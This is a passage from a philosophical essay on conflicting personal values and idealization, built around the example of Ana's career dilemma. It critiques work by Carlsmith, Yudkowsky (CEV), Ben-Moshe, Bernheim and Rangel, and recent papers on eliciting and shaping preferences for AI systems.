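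A defender of the theory can reply that Ana's advisor needs to live only the three lives under consideration, and perhaps a few like them, rather than every possible life. The theory can also leave some cases vague, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. These replies give Ana good reason to consult such an advisor, if she could find one, because the advisor would know much more than she does, but they give weaker support to the claim that the advisor's preferences determine what is good for Ana.

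### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the general view behind these theories, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after idealization. The "because" means that an informed Ana's attitudes make an option best for her, rather than helping her discover which option already was.

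This makes it hard to specify the right kind of idealization. We can test ways of telling the time against the actual time, but there is no independent answer to test an idealization against. Carlsmith thinks that people's values are messy, and that idealization is supposed to make them consistent. If people instead stored a fixed set of values in their minds, we could add information and leave the values alone, but we could also just read the values and wouldn't need idealization.

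The procedure must also differ from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel but would call it an insight afterward. One possible criterion is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. But this would cast suspicion on Ana's love for her father, since she would have loved different parents if she had grown up with them, and few people would dismiss that love as brainwashing. The criterion also fails to exclude the novel, which might work only because of what it says.

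Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by their current attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have after idealization.

Under the first approach, the best candidate is full information, because someone who knew everything would have no reason to wait for further facts before deciding. But only a vastly more powerful mind could hold all that information. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light. His ordinary self would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe insists would be a terrible mistake, though he can't explain why in terms his ordinary self could understand. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has seen something important or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. Carlsmith compares consulting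 him to asking a godlike being that was once your dog whether to have the dog put down.

Full information may also leave the conflict unresolved. If the facts Ana already knows don't determine how much a year with her father is worth compared with a discovery, more facts may not either. We could add requirements, such as that the better-informed Ana be calm or vividly empathetic. But she might favour research when calm and her father when empathetic, so choosing between these requirements would partly decide which value wins. Carlsmith similarly points out that if copies of a person debate and vote, someone has to choose the voting rules.

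Under the second approach, Ana would use whatever procedure she now trusts. This fits the idea that the standard should be her own, but she may be as divided about procedures as she is about careers. She might trust calm analysis in the laboratory and her feelings at her father's table. Her opinions about procedures would also have authority over all her other values, with no explanation of why they should. Watson raised much the same objection to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. And she couldn't be wrong about the procedure, even though people can reasonably change their minds about one after seeing where it leads. If Ana's favourite method implied that she should stop caring about her father, she might well conclude that the method was flawed.

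Under the third approach, Ana would use the procedure she would choose after idealization, but her choice depends on which idealization she went through first. Requiring the person a procedure produces to approve of it is too weak a test, because someone who brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. We could add more checks, but there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of Ana should think about each step for a thousand years, it is unclear why a hundred copies shouldn't think about it for a million.

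Carlsmith allows that different procedures might lead to similar values, or at least to values that agree on a good deal. He doubts that many versions of himself would want to devote their lives to eating bricks. Ana's informed selves might disagree about her career but all want her to avoid drinking so much that she can't work. Idealization may therefore help by ruling out some options, but it could still leave the research post, the clinic and staying at home unranked.

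Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose what to value, and that they can treat their idealized selves as advisors they need not obey. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if the procedure that produced it had seemed ideal.

This invites Carlsmith's own objection to Korsgaard, that Ana can't choose badly if her choice creates the value. He now says that creating one's values involves a kind of choice that is in a sense "infallible", and admits he hasn't fully worked out how it can avoid being arbitrary. He can reply that Ana wouldn't be picking at random, because she already cares about all three options and isn't indifferent between them. That makes her choice intelligible, but it doesn't explain how she could choose wrongly.

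### The same facts in a different order

Carlsmith suggests that people might reach different values if they learned the same things in a different order. A commenter on his post similarly writes that different processes of idealization could strike different balances between one person's desires. Early steps can clearly change who has power in a group, and the commenter thinks something similar can happen inside an incoherent individual.

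Suppose Ana starts with the scores from the earlier weighting example, in which each value has a weight of 1 and the clinic narrowly wins. She then learns everything relevant about all three options. She could learn about the research post first because the offer expires soonest, her father first because he has the most at stake, or the clinic first because it would affect the most patients. All three approaches seem reasonable, and she ends up with the same facts whichever she uses.

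Now suppose that the option she studies first makes a strong impression and raises the weight of the corresponding value to 1.5. She then has a favourite and is harder to persuade when she studies the other two, so the weights of their corresponding values rise only to 1.1.

| What Ana studies first | Research post | Clinic | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | **21.6** | 21.1 | 16.5 |
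| The clinic | 18.4 | **22.7** | 18.5 |
| Her father | 19.2 | 19.1 | **20.5** |

Each procedure gives Ana a different favourite, and none involves a false belief or a mistake in reasoning. Each resulting Ana could also approve of the order that produced her. If the three informed selves voted, their votes would form the same cycle that Ana's values formed before she learned anything.

The numbers are invented, and learning may not affect people this way. If the order of learning made no difference and all three weights rose equally, the clinic would win every time. An experimenter could test whether order matters by giving people with similar values the same information in different orders and comparing their decisions after a delay. A large and lasting difference would be evidence that they had no single set of informed preferences.

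The commenter suggests proceeding in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. Ana could start by getting enough sleep, not drinking, and finding out how ill her father is. Almost any version of her would approve of these steps, and she would probably make a better decision afterwards. The commenter expects this approach to become less useful once it has fixed the obvious problems. In the example, Ana could approve every step of all three procedures and still reach a different result with each.

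### Spread, muddle and leaving options open

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealization as the goal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would try to work out what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". He preferred this to having programmers give the AI a list of moral principles, because they might choose the wrong ones. He presented the idea as unfinished and said he might abandon it within a year. Although the proposal concerns humankind as a whole, it starts from a theory of what one person wants.

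In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, though he says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. So one of Fred's motives outranks another partly because of the kind of person he wants to become.

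Yudkowsky uses three terms to describe how uncertain or remote an extrapolated volition is:

- *Spread* is the degree to which it is unpredictable or random, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is the degree to which it is inconsistent, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.

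Ana's volition has spread if she would choose research, the clinic or her father depending on what she studied first. It is muddled if she would long for her father while in the laboratory and for the laboratory while at home. Her wish to be a better person could reduce the spread if it clearly favoured one life. But it could increase the spread if she is unsure what kind of person to become, because many of her other decisions depend on that.

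When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open and ask a programmer, suspend its work or shut down safely, rather than guess. He accepts that people might not want anything coherent, and he thinks the system should fail visibly instead of inventing an answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a similar restriction, under which the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. Yudkowsky also considers that there might be several stable results, each best by its own standards. He would accept any of them that led to a good world to live in.

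He also wants the system to require more confidence before pursuing a wish than before obeying a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

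A helper who treated Ana this way would warn her against options that nearly all her informed selves would reject, and try to keep the others available, perhaps by asking the laboratory to extend its deadline. That seems better than guessing that she really wants research and presenting the guess as her true wish. But sometimes nobody can keep every option open. If the laboratory refuses and her father has a year to live, leaving the question unanswered means that she stays at home. The helper would then need some other reason for letting her present situation determine the outcome.

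Yudkowsky's treatment of muddle can also put ambivalent people at a disadvantage. He suggests that muddled opposition should count for less when people disagree, though later in the essay he is unsure whether this rule belongs in the AI's initial design. If Ana is torn about staying at home and her sister is certain that Ana should stay, the rule would give Ana's doubts less weight, even though she may be torn because she understands what both lives offer.

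### Guidance a person could come to accept

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people who want to help a friend. They shouldn't act on an extrapolation that the friend wouldn't readily accept once it was explained, or that the friend still rejects after hearing the argument. He argues that people aren't good enough at predicting what others would want, and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Isaiah Berlin gave a similar warning about politics in 1958. Someone who claims to know another person's "real" self can ignore what that person says and describe coercion as giving them what they truly want. The claim may be sincere, because observers tend to find their own values in other people's true selves.

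In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) tries to separate better and worse reasons for interfering. He discusses Mr. R., a 42-year-old man who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and will need a ventilator permanently. A few days after the accident, Mr. R., who has full capacity to make decisions, asks to have the ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because the trauma has cut him off from his long-held values.

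Ben-Moshe calls interference *internal*, in one sense of the term, if its standard comes from the person's own "true" or "ideal" self. The true self consists of their most central and stable values, and the evidence for it usually comes from their past. The ideal self is who they could become with more imagination or coherence, and the evidence for it usually concerns their future. The intern's standard is internal because it comes from Mr. R.'s own values, whereas a doctor uses an external standard if they give blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most people in their society think the patient's religion is mistaken.

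Interference can also be internal in the sense that the person could come to recognize the standard's authority by deliberating. It is external in this sense if they could never recognize it, or could do so only through something like a non-rational conversion. If several people want to delay Ana's decision, their reasons can differ in both respects.

| Whose values the reason appeals to | Ana could come to accept it by deliberating | Ana could not come to accept it by deliberating |
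|---|---|---|
| Her own | Her brother knows she has always wanted to be with their father when he dies. | An advisor says that a fully informed Ana would want a life whose appeal she can't grasp. |
| Someone else's | Her former supervisor believes that talented scientists owe the world their work, and might persuade her. | An aunt believes that daughters must stay at home, which Ana would accept only if pressure wore her down. |

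Ben-Moshe thinks interference is easiest to justify when it is internal in both senses, like the brother's, but that even then it shouldn't damage the person's ability to deliberate. Keeping Mr. R.'s ventilator on leaves him able to think about his decision, whereas lying to him about his condition might not. If Mr. R. talks it through over a long period and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe says the doctors should accept this as what he may really want. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim that the benefits of such interference in medicine outweigh the risks. Many legal systems let a competent patient refuse a ventilator whatever the doctors think of his reasons.

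Mr. R.'s earlier statement is also limited evidence. He made it before he knew what paralysis was like, a weakness it shares with many dementia directives. His present request comes after only a few days of living this way, and he might adapt. This supports asking him to wait, since he can't reverse a decision to die, but it gives much less support to refusing him indefinitely.

Guidance that a person can't recognize needs stronger support, even if it comes from an idealized version of them. Patients who follow medical advice they don't understand can often check whether it stops their pain or helps them walk. If galaxy Joe, Carlsmith's idealized self, tells him what to value, Carlsmith has no similar result to check. Yudkowsky doesn't rule out deferring to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a reason for doing so that people could understand.

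Ben-Moshe's second distinction also has trouble when the order of conversations affects what a person concludes. Ana might come to agree with either her brother or her former supervisor, depending on whom she talked to first. Each man could then truthfully say that she could come to accept his view by deliberating. That doesn't entitle either of them to decide for her, but each can tell her what he thinks she is overlooking, and she can hear from both before she signs the contract.

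## What is lost when a person is recorded as one set of preferences

Ana's brother and her former supervisor can keep talking to her until she signs the contract, but most institutions that serve her can't. An economist valuing a health policy, a hospital matching doctors to posts, or software that plans her week has to work from a record of what she wants. The form of that record limits what anyone can learn from it later.

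### Four ways to record Ana

| Record | What it returns for R, C and H | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, taken in the laboratory | R, then C, then H | The values that rank them differently |
| Only the rankings all her values share | Nothing, since her values agree on no pair | How strongly each value favours an option |
| A weighted committee, with equal weights | C (17), then R (16), then H (15) | Any doubt about the weights |
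| A procedure she continues to control | Nothing until she has followed it | Little about her values, but it may come too late |

A hospital can use the single ranking to fill a vacancy, and an economist can combine it with other people's rankings. But it doesn't show that Ana was torn. If the research post falls through, she goes to the clinic under this ranking, whereas she would have stayed home under one recorded at her father's table.

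The shared rankings never contradict any of her values. They would still place a second research post below the first if it was worse for her career, helped fewer people and was further from her father, so an observer could rule it out without asking her. But one option can't rank above another if it is worse for even one of her values, however small the loss.

The weighted committee keeps Ana's three values visible, and it avoids the cycle associated with Arrow's theorem by using strengths of preference. But its totals are equally definite whether she is sure of the weights or guessed them, even though a small change in the weights can change which option wins.

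The fourth record holds instructions instead of verdicts. Ana might ask people to keep every offer open as long as they can, to let her hear from both her brother and her former supervisor, and to treat her decision as final only if she confirms it a week later. This record preserves the most, but it takes her time and doesn't help someone who needs an answer today.

### Counting only the choices that never conflict

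Economists have usually inferred a single ranking from people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a more cautious rule for people whose choices conflict. Roughly, *x* ranks above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the circumstances. These circumstances include when the choice is made, the order of the options and which option is the default.

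In the morning Ana chooses an evening without wine, but that evening she chooses the wine. She has chosen each option when the other was available, so the rule ranks neither above the other. It also doesn't rank her career options if she follows a different value in each place.

Bernheim and Rangel treat the time at which Ana chooses as a circumstance of the choice, and accept that her preference about wine is then ambiguous. Calling "wine chosen at breakfast" and "wine chosen at nine" different things would remove the conflict, but they argue that Ana's choices would then give no guidance to anyone who had to choose for her. A planner who has to give someone a red car or a green one can ask which they would pick, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. But "wine chosen by Ana at nine" becomes "wine chosen by her sister at nine" when her sister decides, and Ana has never chosen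 between options of that kind.

They treat hunger differently, as part of the outcome, because it affects what eating is like. A craving might count in the same way, but this wouldn't reconcile Ana's choices, because her morning resolution is already about an evening when she will crave a drink.

The rule can't produce a circular ranking. If it did, Ana would never have chosen any option in the circle when the one ranked above it was available, so she could choose nothing when all of them were on offer. Suppose she picks R over C, C over H and H over R, but picks C when all three are available. She has chosen R when C was available and C when R was available, so the rule doesn't rank those two. It still ranks C above H and H above R. This result is odd, because one would expect C to rank above R as well, but it isn't circular.

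Bernheim and Rangel's rule resembles unanimity among Ana's values, but the two can give different results. Suppose she remains torn but picks the research post whenever and wherever she is asked. The rule then ranks research above both alternatives, even though there are still no two options that all her values rank the same way. Bernheim and Rangel contrast their approach with Green and Hojman's, which explains inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences and looks for unanimity among those preferences. A record based only on choices can't distinguish a divided person who chooses consistently from someone with no conflict.

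Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to leave out some choices, such as those a person makes when confused or manipulated. Leaving out Ana's evening choices ranks abstaining above drinking, and leaving out her morning choices reverses the ranking. Some people would trust her morning choices because she is away from temptation then, and others would trust her evening choices because she fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle this. Their rule therefore describes Ana's conflict accurately, but whoever selects the choices must decide which ones have authority.

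### Whether there is a rational person underneath

Many behavioural economists distinguish the preferences that explain someone's choices from the "true" preferences that matter for their welfare. They might treat Ana's evening drinking as an error and try to work out what she would prefer if she were not making that error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method implicitly pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic.

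To find out what Ana's inner agent thinks of the wine, for example, an economist would have to disregard her craving, her tiredness and whatever happens to be on her mind. But these states help determine how much weight she gives to relief and to the next morning. Without them, it is unclear what would fix the weights. Consistency requires only that she use the same weights at breakfast and at nine o'clock, whatever they are.

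The philosopher Daniel Hausman divided the critique into three claims and questioned all of them: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that economists have little evidence about them, and that policies should aim to make choosing easier for people rather than to satisfy such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

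*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes two kinds of rationality to defend the idea of correcting preferences. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can point out that Ana's attitudes don't fit together without assuming that there is a flawless reasoner inside her.

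This works well for clear mistakes. If Ana buys a bottle because she misread its label as alcohol-free, or puts the research post first because she confused two towns with similar names, her other attitudes show what to correct, and she would normally thank anyone who told her. But when there is no such mistake, coherence alone doesn't determine which attitude should change. Her morning and evening attitudes would fit together equally well if she stopped wanting the wine or stopped minding it.

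### Why small questions can miss large priorities

Researchers who want an automated system to reflect someone's values often ask the person to choose between two options in many specific cases, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Software then gives each option a score, using the set of scores that best fits the answers. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the further one option's score is above another's, the more likely the person is to pick it.

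Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what this method loses when one person has several authoritative *priorities*. In their model, each priority is a complete ranking of possible *decision rules*, which specify what to do in every case that might arise. The priorities have weights that add up to 1. They prove that models like Bradley–Terry fit the special case in which the person can judge each case separately under every priority and is never undecided.

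Some priorities apply to a combination of choices and can't be applied to each choice separately. Flanigan and Si's simplest example divides two goods between two people, but the same reasoning applies to Ana's weekend. Suppose she can spend each day either on research or with her father. She gives 90% of the weight to balance, meaning one day for each, and 10% to a slight preference for research. A planning app asks her only, "Research or your father on Saturday?" Balance favours research if she will see her father on Sunday, and it favours her father if she will work on Sunday. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, they cancel out. Her slight preference then decides the answer, so she chooses research for Saturday and, by the same reasoning, for Sunday.

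| Weekend | Balance (90%) | Preference for research (10%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Research on both days | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Her father on both days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The app infers that Ana wants research on both days, which scores 0.10 when 0.95 was possible. Flanigan and Si prove that answers cannot reveal a priority that cancels out in this way. The app's data would fit equally well whether balance had a weight of zero or 90%, however many of these questions it asked.

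Other priorities can produce misleading answers. Suppose Ana wants to spend 55% of her days on research and 45% with her father, and dislikes departures from either share in proportion to their square. Over a weekend, one day of each comes closest to her target, and two days of research come closer than two days with her father. When she is asked about Saturday alone, she therefore gains more by choosing research if Sunday is for her father (0.6) than by choosing her father if Sunday is for research (0.4). If she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, she answers "research", and the same reasoning gives "research" for Sunday. Software that assumes her preference for one day doesn't depend on the other can fit her answers perfectly by concluding that she wants only research.

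These proofs are about a model, and they depend on how the person turns a priority about the whole weekend into an answer about Saturday. Flanigan and Si assume that a person answering about one case treats all the possibilities for the other cases alike. Ana may instead assume that she sees her father every Sunday, and so answer "research" for Saturday to balance the weekend. Her answer would reflect her priority for the whole weekend, but the app would still misread it without information about her assumption. It would be better to ask her to choose between whole weekends.

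### What forced answers cost

Even when each case can be judged separately, a person may be unable to decide. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, in which no priority strongly favors either option, from conflict, in which strong priorities favor different options. For a choice between two options, let *s*⁺ be the weighted sum of the first option's advantages and *s*⁻ the weighted sum of the second's. The person is indifferent if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ falls below a threshold. Otherwise, they are in conflict if the difference between the two sums is too small a share of their total.

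The weighted committee loses this distinction between conflict and indifference. If we divide Ana's scores from the earlier example by ten and give each value a weight of one third, achievement contributes about 0.33 for research (R), while service and family together contribute 0.30 for staying at home (H). The total is about 0.63 and the difference is only 0.03. If both thresholds are 0.25, the difference would have to reach about 0.16 for her to decide, so she is in conflict. She is also in conflict over the other two pairs. Two almost identical research posts could also have totals of 16 and 15, but she would be indifferent between them and could safely toss a coin.

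Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway. Each simulated person had a randomly drawn set of weights and chose among five candidates who differed in five features. When undecided, they made the choice in one of three ways, but the software assumed that nobody was ever undecided. The table shows how much worse the software's eventual choices were, as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates.

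| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the weightiest priority with a clear verdict | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may do little harm when the software makes many routine choices. The worst cases are more worrying for someone like Ana, who will choose a career only once or twice. The software also misjudged the weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people followed their top priority, the software overstated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 13 percentage points. An error of that size would turn a 40% weight on achievement into 53%, and the record would wrongly show achievement outweighing the other two values combined.

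These figures use the weighted total as the correct standard, although Flanigan and Si explicitly decline to claim that the person most prefers the rule with the highest total. If Ana rejects weighted totals for a choice between her father and her career, the simulations don't measure what she would lose.

### The value of "undecided"

An observer can learn more from an "undecided" answer than from a forced one. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many evenings with her father would make up for Ana giving up one published paper, and asks her to choose between the paper and ten evenings. If she takes the evenings, the number is probably below ten, but it could be nine or one. If she can't decide, it is probably near ten.

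In Flanigan and Si's second set of simulations, the software chose each question to be as informative as possible. With both thresholds at 0.4, software that used "undecided" answers brought its error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. Software that learned from forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its assumptions about how people answered were correct. Software that threw away the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34.

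After 25 questions, the average loss from the resulting choices was 0.03% when the software used "undecided" answers, 1.2% when people were forced to choose, and 1.8% when the software discarded the undecided answers. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. But when people were undecided about nearly everything, forced answers worked better.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the benefit may also be smaller if questions are chosen at random rather than by software that looks for the most useful ones.

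Their evidence about real people is much more limited. They examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 participants talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without one, said they wouldn't sleep well after deciding. Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices. These signs included going back and forth and saying the choice was hard, but also hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. Other researchers have found that participants often choose "undecided" when they can. So people do seem to feel torn and can report it, but no experiment here shows that these reports would save 75 questions with a real Ana.

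Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words first, then using the comparisons to estimate the weights. This would tell the planning app that Ana cares about balance. But someone still has to translate "balance" into a formula. The experiments on thinking of oneself as multiple also suggest that asking people to list their priorities may change what they report.

### Making a person more coherent

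*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the observation that an AI system can change what its users want while serving them. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. It then proposes limits on how a system may influence these layers over time. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments.

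The limit that matters most for Ana is *inner coherence*. The system measures how much her layers disagree at each step and adds up the disagreement over time, possibly giving less weight to later steps. It must keep the total below a set tolerance. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who earns money to support their family but works so much that the family suffers. They suggest that restoring coherence may require revising the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again.

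That seems right for their example, because the work was supposed to be for the family's good. But the formula doesn't require this solution. One of the measures they suggest treats the layers symmetrically when it compares the actions each one favours, so the disagreement would fall just as much if the person stopped caring about their family. A system could also make Ana's evenings coherent by weakening her wish for wine or by persuading her that her resolution was silly. If it simply looked for the easiest way to reduce the disagreement, it would change whichever of the two was easier to change.

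Giving the higher layer priority would prevent this, but it would also decide in advance that the higher layer speaks for the person. Huck Finn's conscience would count as a value and his reluctance to betray Jim might look like a passing want, in which case the system would help him turn Jim in. Ranking the layers also wouldn't settle Ana's career choice, because achievement, service and family are all lasting values and belong to the same layer.

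The tolerance creates further pressure to choose. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as the amount of conflict a system may *induce*, but their formula counts all the conflict that occurs. Suppose Ana's disagreement measures 0.5 a day while she thinks about the research post. Without discounting, the total after 30 days is 15. If the tolerance is 10, a system that leaves her alone exceeds it, while one that talks her into any of the three options within two weeks might comply. A fairer measure would compare her conflict with what she would have experienced without the system.

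Their other limits help somewhat. A policy must satisfy the person as they will be at the end, it may not change their preferences too much or too fast, and it may not make their factual errors worse. But Ana might end up content in any of her three lives, so the first limit wouldn't favour one life over another. It could even reward a system for making her easier to please. The limit on change depends on a baseline, such as what she would have come to want with little or no intervention, and Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open.

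Kanwal and Tran also want a system to preserve a person's options when its estimate of their preferences is uncertain or internally conflicted. This is closer to what Ana needs, and it resembles the restraint Yudkowsky wanted when coherent extrapolated volition gives no clear answer. But it is in tension with the coherence limit, because a system has to treat her conflict either as a fault to reduce or as a reason to leave her choices open. Kanwal and Tran accept that their limits reflect normative choices and are not uniquely correct, and how to treat such a conflict is one of the choices they would have to make.

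A system that promotes coherence therefore doesn't always choose which part of a person wins. When a means is failing to achieve its end, changing the means may serve everything the person cares about. But if Ana's ends conflict, someone has to choose which will give way, and a system that pushes for coherence before she has chosen makes that choice for her.

### A model that can take either side

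A second proposal is to train a language model to represent both sides of a conflict. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 4,652 dilemmas in which opposing preferences favor different actions. The preferences concern risk, competition, decision-making style and whether to take a reward now or later. Their method, *preference-paired fine-tuning*, trains the model on two answers to the same dilemma together, one for each side.

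In the main test, the researchers told a model which preference to follow and checked whether it picked a matching option. They compared their method with several others, some of which used examples from only one side.

| Model | Best method using one side | Best other method using both sides | Paired fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.4% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
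| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 87.0% | 88.9% |

All three are small models. Including both sides clearly helped, while the training method added less, especially for the two larger models. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.67% comes from a different set of questions, on which ordinary fine-tuning with both sides did equally well. The abstract also gives 44.76% as the improvement in matching individual users, but in the results that figure is the smallest model's accuracy on a harder test in which it had to select every matching option.

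This test measures whether a model can follow a preference once someone has specified it, although the paper's title is about resolving conflicting values. For a particular user, Wang and colleagues have the model infer the preference from three items of that user's history. If those three items come from Ana's evenings, the model will probably treat her as someone who wants rewards now, and if they come from her mornings, as someone willing to wait. The choice of items would then determine which of her preferences the model served. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet track a person's preferences over the long term, and that its opposed pairs don't capture the complexity of human values.

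The same ability could be more useful if the model didn't have to pick a side. Ana could ask for the best case for the research post and the best case for her father, and a model trained on both sides might be less likely to make a weak case for one of them. An experimenter could check whether people with known conflicts recognised their own reasons in both answers. The tests reported so far used labelled options and ratings by another language model, so they can't show whether people would recognise their reasons.

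### Keeping Ana in charge of the record

An assistant that let Ana control the procedure could store all three of her rankings, with the time and place of each choice. It could accept "undecided" as an answer, ask her about whole weekends as well as single days, correct her if she misread a label, and warn her about options that are worse by all her values. It could do all of this without deciding which value represents her.

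She would still have to decide who may change the instructions. Suppose she tells the assistant at breakfast not to order wine. If she can cancel this instantly at nine that evening, her evening self decides whether wine is ordered, but if cancellations take effect the next morning, her morning self does. As with a binding contract, this is a problem only if she accepts the delay at breakfast and rejects it in the evening. In that case, the assistant's designers favor one self over the other whichever default they choose.

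The career choice is easier in this respect, because Ana can set the terms with all three values in mind. But the research post has a deadline, so her instructions also need to cover what should happen if she runs out of time.
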